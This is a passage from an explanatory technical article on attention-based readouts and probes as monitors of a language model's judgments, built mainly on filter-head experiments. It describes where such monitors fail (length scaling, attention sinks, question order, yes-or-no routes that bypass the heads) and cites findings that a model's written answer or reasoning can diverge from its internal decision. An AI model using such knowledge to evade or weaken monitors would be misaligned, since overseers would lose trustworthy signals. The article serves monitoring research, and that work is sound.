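# Reading a language model's judgments from where it attends

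## Three ways to read a model's judgment

An attention readout is a method for inferring what a language model judges about a text from the words that parts of the model attend to, rather than from its written reply. The method comes from interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, and in particular from experiments on how models pick items from a list. People who work on AI safety have reason to want such a method because a model's written answer can differ from what the model computed while producing it, and they would miss the difference if they checked only the answer.

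The simplest way is to look for false statements. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) took short passages that mix true and false sentences, such as a life of the astronomer Carl Sagan that credits him with *The God Delusion*. After each passage they put a question, given on the project's web page as "Which of the above statements are false?", followed by "Answer:". The model, Meta's Llama-70B, did not have to answer. The researchers recorded which earlier words a few dozen of its attention heads, which they call filter heads, attended to from the last token of the prompt, the colon. In the published examples, the heads attend to the last word of each false sentence, which makes sense because a sentence can turn false at its last word.

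A picture like that is still some way from a monitor, which runs beside a model in use and has to make a decision on every text without a person checking. A monitor for false statements would have to determine whether a text contains any sentences that the model takes to be false, and pick them out. Its score would have to mean the same thing in a text of four sentences as in one of four hundred. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what this takes in practice for a monitor that detects requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave false alarms on harmless traffic more weight than any other error. They also tested their detectors on long documents and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), neither of which appeared in the training data.

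### How a head picks out a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a vector for each token. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream or hidden state. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's.

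From the vector at the current token, a head computes a query. From the vector at each token so far, it computes a key and a value. The score of token $i$ is the inner product of query and key, scaled by the length $d$ of the two vectors: $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights,

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which are all positive and sum to one. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the current token's residual stream.

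A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the false-statement prompt the question comes last, so the model computes the key of every sentence before it reaches the word "false". A head can therefore use the question only through the query. Sharma and colleagues argue that the heads they studied work this way, with the criterion in the query and each item's properties in its key. To score an item that spans several tokens, they sum the attention weights over those tokens.

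A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token matches the query. In almost every trained transformer, that attention goes to the first token, usually a beginning-of-text marker with no meaning of its own (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Tokens that absorb spare attention in this way are called attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other common models the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of heads. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and found that about 60% of the attention went to sinks. He defined sinks broadly, including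 newlines and the first 64 positions of each 2,048-token passage.

Most attention to the first token, the attention sink, has little effect because that token's value vector is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, set that vector to exactly zero and saw almost no loss in performance. Many heads are therefore effectively switched off when they attend mostly to the sink.

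At an early layer of Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the residual stream was 712 times as large at the first newline as at the median token, while the later newlines he measured looked ordinary. If a prompt puts each sentence on its own line, a monitor that counts the first newline as part of the first sentence could flag that sentence as suspicious in every text.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a passage has four sentences, each treated as a single token, with one sink in front. A head at the end of the appended question gives the sentences scores of 1.0, 1.2, 3.5 and 0.8, and gives the sink 4.0. The exponentials are 2.7, 3.3, 33.1 and 2.2 for the sentences and 54.6 for the sink. The third sentence receives 33.1 out of 41.4, or about 80%, of the attention that goes to sentences. The four sentences together receive 41.4 out of 96.0, or 43%, of the total attention. A monitor that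 flags the third sentence looks reasonable.

If we replace the third sentence with a true one, so that the scores are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the second sentence ranks first with 31% of the attention paid to sentences, although nothing about it has changed. The sentences together now receive only 16% of the total attention. The no-match problem is that some sentence always ranks first, so a monitor cannot tell from the top-ranked sentence alone that nothing in the passage is false.

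A few more invented cases, with the sink still at 4.0, show how far simple repairs go.

| Passage | Sentence scores | Top sentence's share of attention to sentences | All sentences' share of total attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sentences, one false | 1.0, 1.2, 3.5, 0.8 | 80% | 43% |
| Four sentences, none false | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 31% | 16% |
| Four sentences, all false | 3.5 each | 25% | 71% |
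| Forty sentences, one false | 3.5 once, 1.0 for the rest | 24% | 72% |
| Forty sentences, none false | 1.0 each | 2.5% | 67% |

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only when the top sentence takes more than half of the attention paid to sentences. That rule works for the first two rows but fails on the third, where four false sentences split the attention evenly, just as four true sentences with equal scores would. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on their common level. *What Softmax Throws Away* (Yu and Ha, 2026) makes a closely related point about a head's output. If the same pattern of evidence is repeated, the numerator and denominator grow together and the output stays the same, so it reflects the relative weight of each piece of evidence but not the total amount.

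The sink brings some of this back, since it gives the sentences something outside themselves to compete with. Fu and colleagues derive the exact relation. If $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the weight on the sink and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, then

$$1 - a_{\text{sink}} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i} e^{s_i} - s_{\text{sink}}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over everything except the sink. In the first row of the table the logarithm of 41.4 is 3.72. Subtracting 4.0 gives −0.28, and the logistic function turns that into 0.43. So the share of attention that escapes the sink measures how strongly the sentences match as a group, and in a short passage it separates "all false" from "none false" very well.

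Attention weights are hard to compare across texts of different lengths. Forty true sentences together draw 67% of the attention, which is more than four sentences draw when one of them is plainly false. The false sentence's share of the attention to sentences also drops from 80% to 24% when there are more sentences. A lemma in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, each item's weight must shrink roughly as one over the number of items. A threshold on attention weights that works for short texts will therefore fail on texts that are long enough. One alternative is to use the raw scores before softmax, which don't shrink as items are added. But adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a raw score of 3.5 after one question may not mean the same as it does after another.

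### What a full sink can mean

A high sink share might indicate that nothing matches, and some theory supports this reading. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studies a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proves that any one-layer softmax model with vanishing error on this task must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever the trigger is missing. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to one solves the same task without a sink. Some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo reproduces earlier examples of a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on ordinary prose.

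These results concern a head that has no search to perform. The false-statement prompt always contains the question, so the head always has a search to perform, and a monitor would depend on where its attention goes when it finds no match. There is less evidence on this, and it is less encouraging. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports tests in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long document. When the model failed and made something up, the heads that normally fetch the sentence attended mostly to the first token, even though the sentence was in the document. A monitor that took this attention to the first token as a sign that the sentence was missing would have been wrong in the same cases as the model.

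Filter heads may also not be what the model uses to decide whether a list contains a matching item. Sharma and colleagues asked Llama-70B yes-or-no questions, such as whether a list contains a kitchen appliance, and then disabled the 21 heads that their search had linked to this task. Accuracy stayed at 98.6%. The model evidently has another way to answer these questions, and the attention of these heads may not reflect the answer it reaches that way.

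Attention weights also don't show what a head does with a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two mechanisms behind the same attention pattern in vision transformers, which process images. Some sinks have a near-zero value vector and switch the head off. Others have a value vector of ordinary size, and the head uses them to broadcast shared information to many positions at once. Telling the two apart requires the value vectors as well as the weights. The proportions may not carry over to language models, but checking takes little work.

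A rule based on sink share would also apply to only one model design. According to Fu and colleagues, Llama 2 and 3 use the first token as their sink, while GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 replace it with a learned number in the softmax denominator. Qwen3.5 has a separate gate that scales each head's output up or down, so a head can be turned off without changing its attention weights.

Some judgments don't correspond to any location in the text. If a doctor's note leaves out an allergy, there is no token for the omission and so no key for a query to match. Experiments in *AbsenceBench* (2025) support this explanation of why models are poor at noticing missing text. Performance improved consistently when the experimenters inserted a marker such as "<missing line>" at each gap. A monitor can't use this fix because it would have to know where the gaps are before marking them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence,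 Not Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. Verification confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses, compared with 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An attention readout that works by pointing to tokens is unlikely to do better, because omitted text has no tokens.

### Probes, verbal answers and some false friends

The main alternative to reading attention is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To build one, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the model on them, and save the vectors $x_j$ at one layer. In the simplest version, they fit a single direction $w$ so that the average of $w \cdot x_j$ over the tokens is high for one label and low for the other. The probe needs no appended question, because it uses vectors that the model already computes while processing the text. It does need labels, however,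 and it can learn the task from them instead of revealing what the hidden states encode. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats this warning from earlier work on probing.

A verbal answer is the model's reply to a direct question. Researchers can read it from the text of the reply or from the probabilities the model assigns to answer tokens such as "Yes" and "No". Kramár and colleagues compare probes with a version of this method, in which they join the user's request to a fixed instruction, give both to a language model, and parse the response. The model that answers can be the one under observation or a different one, but the answer is evidence about the observed model's own judgment only if that model gives it.

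The attention readout falls between these two. It depends on a question, like the verbal answer, and uses internal vectors, like the probe. It doesn't require labeled true and false sentences, but choosing the heads does require examples. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs using lists of everyday objects, then applied them to false statements without any training on truth.

Attention probes sound like the same thing and are not. The research group EleutherAI describes the design. A trained query vector $q$ gives each token a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the probe adds up a second trained reading $v$ of each token in proportion:

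$$f = \sum_j \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}} \,(v \cdot x_j).$$

This method pools hidden states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that information spreads over a text, so pooling can recover signal that no single position retains. The formula does not use the model's own attention weights, so a plot of the probe's weights shows which words helped the probe fit its labels, but not which words the model's heads attended to. On a set of short biographies, for example, EleutherAI's probe attended to words that indicate gender.

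Attention statistics come from the model's own heads, but they summarise the shape of the attention, such as how widely it spreads or how much of it goes to sinks, and the prompt contains no evaluative question. In his census, for example, Oskin treats the attention mass on sinks as a head's "rate of abstention", and finds that the median head puts at least 90% of its attention on sinks at 3.8% of positions. This measures how heads behave while the model processes novels, not how the model judges them.

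### What the reading is a reading of

A readout can target three things: the correct answer, the model's own judgment, or whatever drives its output. Suppose a passage states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The statement is false, but a poorly trained model might judge it true and still reply "false" because the user hinted at that answer. The three targets usually coincide, so it is easy to measure one and report another.

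Research on language models gives reasons to distinguish these three readings. *Not One Belief* reviews an earlier finding that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. In another finding it reviews, several models stated how confident they were and later chose whether to commit to an answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether they were right, but calibrated token probabilities, which also look like a measure of confidence, tracked correctness.

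Probe results are also hard to interpret. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Even when a probe reads information correctly, the model may not use it. Yu and Ha changed the softmax normalisation in a system that answers from retrieved passages, which made it easier to recover from the hidden states whether the evidence was complete. But the component that used those states to make a decision did not improve.

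The targets also differ when a model writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: an attention probe, an answer the model is forced to give immediately, and a monitor that reads the reasoning so far. On a general-knowledge test, the probe and the forced answer were accurate much earlier than the monitor. The models had apparently settled on an answer while the text still read like deliberation.

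Accuracy against known labels measures only the first target. If a readout picks the false sentence 95% of the time and the model is right 95% of the time, the two figures do not show whether the readout follows the model's judgment or something else that correlates with truth. Cases where the model is wrong can help distinguish these possibilities, as can experiments that change an internal vector and check whether the output changes with it.

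Faithfulness is the degree to which a readout reports the judgment that the model computes and acts on. A faithful readout of a mistaken model is wrong whenever the model is, which makes it useful for detecting lies but unreliable for checking facts. Robustness is whether the readout keeps working when the inputs change, as in the forty-sentence rows of the table, or when training tends to undermine it. If developers penalise a model each time a monitor raises an alarm, the model may keep the same behaviour but produce a weaker internal signal. Resource requirements include computation, labelled data and engineering. An attention readout adds the tokens of its question to every text it checks, and common fast implementations of attention never store the weights it needs, so a monitor has to recompute them for the last token.

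## Intervention experiments on the heads that select items

A head may attend to the right item and still have no effect on the model's answer. It may also attend to an item only because an earlier layer has already selected it. Attention patterns alone can't rule out either possibility, so Sharma and colleagues (ICLR 2026) replaced the criterion in the heads' queries and checked whether the model's answer changed with it.

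### Moving a query between two lists

The basic experiment uses activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with the vector from another run. It takes three runs of Llama-70B. In an example from the slides of Sharma and colleagues, the first prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and ends with an instruction to find the fruit, followed by "Answer:". The researchers save the query that one filter head computes at the final colon. The second prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle. The head attends to the scooter. In the third run, the researchers repeat the second prompt but replace the head's query at the colon with the saved one, and the head attends to the peach.

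The second prompt never mentions fruit, and the first list has no peach in it, so the saved query must carry something like "is a fruit" in a form that works on other lists. The researchers save the query before the model applies its position encoding, the step that makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. The transfer still works, which suggests that these heads match items mostly by meaning and very little by position.

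A query affects a head's output only through the attention weights, since the values that the head copies don't depend on it. If the patched query changes the model's answer, the change has to pass through where the heads attend, which is what an attention readout records. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) tests this link more directly, in a study of how persuasive text changes a model's answers. The experimenters patched the output of earlier layers and recorded how the attention of a few "decision heads" shifted at the last token of the prompt. They then replayed the shifted attention without the patch, and in another run applied the patch with the attention frozen. The decision heads' attention patterns accounted for a substantial part of the effect, but not all of it.

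### How the search settled on 79 heads

Patching one head is often not enough to change the model's output, because the other filter heads still hold the old criterion and backup components can compensate. Patching only the strongest head, number 19 in layer 35, raises the logit of the target item by about 3.5 on average, and patching only the next strongest raises it by about 1.4. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities.

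To find a group of heads that could change the answer together, Sharma and colleagues gave each head $h$ a switch $m_h$ and set its query at the last token to

$$q_h = m_h\, q_h^{\text{src}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{dest}},$$

where $q_h^{\text{src}}$ comes from the first prompt (the source) and $q_h^{\text{dest}}$ from the second (the destination). A switch at 1 patches the head and a switch at 0 leaves it alone. They then trained all the switches at once to minimise

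$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}(c_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \neq c_{\text{targ}}} \text{logit}(c) + \lambda \sum_h |m_h| .$$

Here $c_{\text{targ}}$ is the item in the second list that meets the first prompt's criterion, such as the peach, and $n$ is the number of items in that list. The first two terms reward switches that raise the target's logit above the average logit of the other items. The last term penalizes each head switched on, so that only useful heads stay on. Setting $\lambda = 0.02$ gave the best results. Lower values let in heads that added noise, and higher values removed heads that were necessary for the task. On 1,024 examples of object lists, the search selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle of the model's 80 layers.

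This objective does not include attention weights. The search picks heads for their effect on the answer, so the fact that their combined attention lands on the matching items is a finding rather than a result of how the heads were chosen. Sharma and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of ranking heads by how much more they attend to the correct item than to the most-attended wrong one. Both methods selected 79 heads, but the group chosen by attention had less control over the answer than the group chosen by the trained switches. A monitor built from the heads with the clearest attention patterns is therefore likely to use a somewhat different set from the heads the model relies on most.

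### How often the answer follows the query

The causality score is the share of prompt pairs in which patching the selected heads gives the target item, $c_{\text{targ}}$, the highest logit among the items in the second list. The researchers build the pairs so that the first prompt's answer, the second prompt's answer and the target are three different items, so copying over the old answer doesn't count as a success. They use only prompts that the model answers correctly without intervention.

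A patch that does nothing scores about zero, because the model still gives the second prompt's own answer. Patching 79 random heads scored 0.00. So 0.5 is well above the baseline here, although it would be no better than guessing on a yes-or-no test.

The 79 heads scored 0.863 for object categories. Sharma and colleagues then kept the same heads but changed the criterion, and repeated the procedure in three other models. The "reminder" in the table is a line placed before the list, such as an instruction to recall the listed people's nationalities.

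| Criterion | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Landmark's country, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
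| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

Heads found using fruit and vehicles work almost as well for actors and politicians, which is good evidence that they apply criteria in general. The drop for nationality is harder to interpret. Llama-70B picks the person from the right country 99% of the time, so it has the knowledge, yet moving the query changes its choice in only half the trials. The reminder raises that share by about ten points. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads work better when the relevant fact is already in the items' vectors, where the keys can pick it up.

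Judging whether a sentence about Carl Sagan is false also depends on recalling a fact about a particular person. I expect this judgment to behave more like nationality than like fruit, but the causality experiments don't include truth as a criterion.

The heads are close to useless for rhymes. In single examples, their attention also fails to settle on the right items when the criterion is the number of letters or alphabetical order. It settles on the right items for negated criteria, finding the odd one out and some arithmetic, though Sharma and colleagues only illustrate these cases without measuring them. These heads would be a poor choice for detecting something in a text's form, such as a message spelled out in the first letters of its lines.

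Every score in the table comes from cases where the model was right to begin with. That suits an experiment about mechanism, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for a monitor, where the model's judgment differs from the correct answer.

### What a saved query contains

A saved query might encode the answer rather than the criterion. If the answer to the first prompt was a plum, a query that matches plums would also match an apple better than a watch, and the experiment would give the same result. To rule this out, Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts in which no item met the criterion. The score was still 0.80 (410 successes in 512 trials). The query therefore encodes the criterion even when no item in the list meets it. This only partly solves the no-match problem for a monitor, because the score depends on the second list, which does contain a match, and doesn't measure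 where the heads attend in the first.

Queries can also be combined by adding them. The sum of the "fruit" query and the "vehicle" query works on a third list as "fruit or vehicle", with a score of 0.65. A monitor might combine several criteria this way to save passes through the model, at some loss of accuracy.

The patched query also carries information about the answer's position. When the patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the second list at the same position the answer had held in the first. Averaging the query over several versions of the first prompt, each with the answer in a different position, raised scores by seven to ten points, and the main results use this average. The position information probably gets in because the filter heads are at different depths, so a later head's query can include what earlier heads have written into the residual stream. If so, a readout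 that pools all 79 heads mixes some that make the selection with others that respond to a selection already under way.

The queries also transfer between languages and layouts. In Gemma-27B, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 across every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Moving a query from an English prompt to a Thai one scored 0.85, slightly higher than moving it between two English prompts. Switching between a single line and a bulleted list made almost no difference. In Llama-70B, scores stayed near 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list. This is encouraging for short passages, but the list was much shorter than a document of several hundred sentences.

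All four models are from the Llama and Gemma families, and Sharma and colleagues note that other families may select items differently. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at how models apply logical rules. In Qwen3, phi-4 and Llama models, the heads that match a rule's conditions are also concentrated in the middle layers. These heads do a similar job in a similar place, but that doesn't establish that they are the same kind of head.

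### Swapping the keys

If the query holds the criterion, the key should hold the properties of each item. To test this, Sharma and colleagues patched in the "fruit" query as before, then also swapped the keys of two items in the list, for example the peach and the watch. The heads should now attend to the watch, which is neither a fruit nor the vehicle that the prompt asked for. The model chose the item with the fruit's key in 432 of 552 trials, a score of 0.783. The experiment used only items that fit in a single token.

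The match between query and key also uses a small part of what the two vectors could represent. The researchers split each head's matching operation into separate directions and patched only those that mattered for the task. Patching these directions in the filter heads alone still gave 0.766 for objects and 0.752 for professions.

It is less clear what the heads pass on after they find a match. Sharma and colleagues patched the heads' outputs instead of their queries, between prompts that listed the same items in different orders. This raised the logits of both the item the heads had selected in the first prompt and the item in the same position in the second prompt. The heads' outputs seem to carry both the selected item's identity and its position, though the researchers call the result somewhat inconclusive.

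These tests look for one target at a time, but a text can contain several false sentences. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) covers a case with several matches in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The prompt asks about a shape that appears in four of the image's six panels. The selecting heads put 79.6% of their image attention on those four panels, compared with the 67% that an even spread over all six would give. They put only slightly more on the panel that the model names first than on each of the other three. At least in this model, what the heads write into the residual stream separates matches from non-matches far better than their attention weights do. A trained probe predicts from that output, with 97.7% accuracy, whether a given panel contains the shape.

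### Whether the model needs these heads

Patching shows that the heads can change the answer, while ablation (disabling a component) tests whether the model can do without them. Sharma and colleagues disabled a head by forcing it, at the last token, to take information only from the beginning-of-text marker, as it would if all its attention had gone to the sink. They ran a separate search for each of six tasks, disabled the heads it found, and compared the result with disabling random heads. Without ablation, the model answers all of these test prompts correctly.

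| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is any match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

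An accuracy of 22.5% is about what guessing among four or five items would give, so without these heads the model has more or less lost the ability to pick the right item. The 0.4% for option letters is well below guessing, so disabling those heads probably breaks something else too, perhaps the step that turns a chosen item into a letter.

The damage is specific to the filter heads. Sharma and colleagues also disabled 79 "function vector" heads, which earlier work had found to carry a summary of a task from worked examples. These heads are in the same layers as the filter heads, but only seven belong to both groups. Disabling all 79 lowered accuracy to 88.3%. Patching their queries had almost no effect on which item the model chose, with a causality score of 0.002.

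### When the question comes first

These results all hold for prompts in which the question follows the list. When both prompts open with the question, the causality score falls from 0.824 to 0.055 in Gemma-27B and to almost zero in Llama-70B, although the models are about as accurate either way.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a distinction from programming. A program can evaluate something lazily, when it needs the result, or eagerly, as soon as the inputs are available. If the question comes last, the filter heads make the selection at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's own vectors as a flag, so that at the end it only has to find the flagged item.

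The researchers tested this in two ways. The simpler test removed the flags by replacing each list item's residual-stream vectors, at every layer, with vectors for the same word from a neutral text that contained no question. The new vectors for "peach" still represent the word, but they can't depend on whether the prompt asked for a fruit. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came before the list, but was still 96.1% when it came after.

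The stronger test plants a flag on the wrong item. The slides of Sharma and colleagues give an example with a list of a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. Two prompts use this list, one opening with a question about the vehicle and the other with a question about the fruit. The experiment then has two parts:

1. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last two tokens from one prompt into the other, at a single layer. Repeating this layer by layer shows how far the decision has formed at each depth.
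2. They replace the vectors of every item, at all layers. The monkey's vectors come from a prompt that asked for an animal, where the monkey was the right answer. The other items' vectors come from prompts in which they were wrong answers, such as the watch in a prompt that asked for furniture.

The list still contains the same five things, but now only the monkey comes from a context in which it was a match. When the copying in the first part happens at an early layer, the model consistently answers "Monkey", though neither prompt asked for an animal. At late layers, the copied tokens already contain the decision from the other prompt, so the model gives that answer instead. When the question comes last, copying the flag that marks a match makes almost no difference at any layer, because the model computed the items' vectors before it reached any question and they contain no such flag.

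I find this convincing evidence that the model stores something about the match in the items. But "flag" is only a convenient name for it, because the experiment moves everything an item's vectors picked up from their context and doesn't isolate one direction that represents "match".

The two routes also operate in parallel. In Gemma-27B, moving a query from a prompt with the question last into one with the question first still changed the answer in 41% of trials. The filter heads can evidently outweigh the flags if their query is strong enough, but they usually don't.

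A good reason to put a monitor's question at the end is that the model then uses the on-demand route. In ordinary use, however, the criterion often comes first. For example, if the system prompt contains an instruction to refuse harmful requests, the model could mark harmful content while reading the request. The appended question would then trigger a second selection, and its result might differ from the mark that the model acts on. This is an inference from the question-order results, which concern lists of objects. If it is right, it also matters for robustness, because training that weakens one route could leave the other in place.

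### Questions that may bypass the heads

The yes-or-no task in the last row of the ablation table is the most difficult for monitoring. The ablation result suggests that the model can bypass the filter heads on this task, as does Sharma and colleagues' finding that moving queries between yes-or-no prompts has little effect on the answers.

A monitor first has to decide whether anything harmful is present. "Is anything here harmful?" resembles the task that doesn't depend on filter heads, while "Which of these is harmful?" resembles the tasks that do. If these resemblances hold, the attention of these heads would be a reasonable guide to which item the model would pick out, but a poor guide to whether it thinks there is anything to pick. Rewording the appended question as a yes-or-no question wouldn't help, because the answer would then form elsewhere in the model. Both points are inferences,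 since the experiments used kitchen appliances and animals and included no questions about harm.

The evidence for this inference has a gap. The search on the yes-or-no task was for heads whose queries change the answer, and it didn't find good ones. Disabling the 21 heads it returned shows that the model can do without those heads, but the model may still need the 79 heads that pick items. A better test would be to disable those 79 and then ask whether the list contains a match, which would take little compute.

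A model can also make up for the loss of such heads by writing out its reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examines how vision-language models solve puzzles that depend on the relation between objects. Setting the output of the three most important heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model reasoned in text before answering, with those heads still set to zero, its accuracy returned to 100%. The experiments on filter heads all examined the model's first answer token, with no reasoning before it. It is therefore unknown whether filter heads matter as much when a model reasons in text first, as current models often do.

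### A concept probe without training

The queries of filter heads also have a use that doesn't involve reading attention. Sharma and colleagues turned one head into a classifier for concepts. They wrote a prompt for each class, such as "find the animal" or "find the vehicle", and saved the head's query $q_c$ from each one. To classify a new word, they took its hidden state $h$, multiplied it by the head's key matrix $W_K$ as the head itself would, and chose the class whose query gave the largest inner product:

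$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; q_c \cdot W_K h .$$

The researchers tested this probe with head 19 of layer 35 on 238 objects from 16 classes, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. As a baseline, they replaced the queries with the model's output vectors for the class names. The probe classified the objects well without any training, although finding the head had required a search over labeled examples.

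For a monitor, this has some advantages over reading attention. The researchers can save the queries once and reuse them, so they don't have to append a question to each text. There is also no softmax, so a sentence's score doesn't shrink as the text gets longer or lose weight to an attention sink.

The formula's drawback is that it compares many queries on one key, whereas a head normally compares many keys under one query. Raw scores from different queries need not be on the same scale, so a query vector with a large norm could win too often. The results on objects suggest that this isn't a serious problem for everyday categories. The formula also always returns one of the classes it was given, even when none fits, which is another form of the no-match problem. Detecting false statements would require either a second query to compare against, perhaps from "Which of these statements are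 true?", or a threshold set with labelled examples, which would mean the method needed training data.

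## Tests on true answers and false statements

Sharma and colleagues published attention plots for two passages with planted false statements, using the 79 heads they had identified from lists of objects.

The Carl Sagan passage has five sentences, one of them false. The false sentence credits him with the 1978 Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*, which Richard Dawkins published in 2006. Sagan won that prize for *The Dragons of Eden*. The other passage describes the film *ET* in eight sentences, two of them false. One calls the film a classic of romantic comedy, and the other names Christopher Nolan as the director. In both passages, attention concentrates on the last token of each false sentence.

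There are 28 ways to choose two sentences out of eight, so a random choice would get both passages right about once in 140 tries. The plots are therefore some evidence that heads found with fruit and vehicles also respond to falsehood. They show very little about how reliably this happens, since there are only two passages and no accuracy figure. No later test seems to measure that reliability.

The readout also shows only which sentence to check, not which words. In the Sagan sentence, the error is the book's title, but the attention goes to the end of the sentence, after the year.

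Sharma and colleagues give two similar demonstrations for sentiment, where the aim is to pick out the negative sentences in a review. One review calls *Jaws* boring but praises its music, and the other describes a keyboard with responsive keys and a poor battery. The keyboard review's last sentence calls the product decent but with drawbacks. That sentence has no clear label, so a proper test would need a rule for mixed sentences.

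A proper test on false statements would be fairly easy to score, because the experimenter knows where the planted errors are. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), which studies models that leave false premises uncorrected during routine tasks, evaluates a method for locating those premises. The paper matches the characters of the false text to the model's tokens and compares the positions of those tokens with the positions the method returns. The same procedure would work for attention on planted sentences.

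### The QK-score

The closest thing to a measured test uses multiple-choice questions. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) compared a model's written answers with the choices of a single attention head in *Listening to the Wise Few*, which they have since revised. They call the heads that choose well "select-and-copy" heads, because they attend to the right option and copy information from it to the end of the prompt.

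Each prompt gives a question, then the options on separate lines with letters, then "Answer:". For a given head, the QK-score of option $i$ is

$$S(i) = q_N \cdot k_{t_i},$$

where $q_N$ is the query at the last token of the prompt and $k_{t_i}$ is the key at the line break that ends the option. The line break is a sensible place to look because the model has read the whole option by then. The head's choice is the option with the highest score.

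The two vectors come from before the position encoding. The models in these experiments use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. In normal operation the head therefore computes

$$q_N \cdot R_{t_i - N}\, k_{t_i},$$

where the rotation $R$ depends on how far the option is from the end of the prompt. Two equally good options can get different scores only because one is higher up the list. Leaving out the rotation removes that effect, but the QK-score is then not quite what the head uses, and the option with the highest score may not be the one that receives the most attention.

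In practice, choosing by ordinary attention weights often gives similar results to choosing by QK-score. In Llama-3.1-8B, without examples in the prompt, attention weights came within a point of the QK-score on three of four benchmarks and were about four points worse on the fourth, HellaSwag. The results below are therefore reasonable evidence about attention as well, at least for short lists.

To choose the head, Tulchinskii and colleagues took 5% of the questions in each benchmark, used the labels to find the head with the highest accuracy, and tested that head on the rest. They also devised a way to rank heads without labels:

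$$\text{HeadScore} = \bar{A}\,(1 - f).$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average total attention the head gives to the line breaks after the options, and $f$ is the share of questions on which it prefers its most common choice. A head that ignores the options scores low, and so does a head that always prefers option D. In the three models for which they plot the ranking, the top-ranked head was accurate on all the benchmarks. But they note that some other high-scoring heads were inaccurate, so the ranking is better for shortlisting heads than for replacing a labelled test.

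### Where a head beats the written answer

The experiments use four benchmarks to test 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. MMLU consists of exam questions, and CosmosQA tests reading comprehension. In HellaSwag the model picks the best ending for a short text, and in HaluDialogue it picks the most suitable reply in a conversation. Every question has four real options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which are never correct, so random guessing among all six is right about 17% of the time.

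The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the larger models, with no examples in the prompt. "Instruct" marks a model that its developer trained further to follow instructions. A base model has only learned to continue text.

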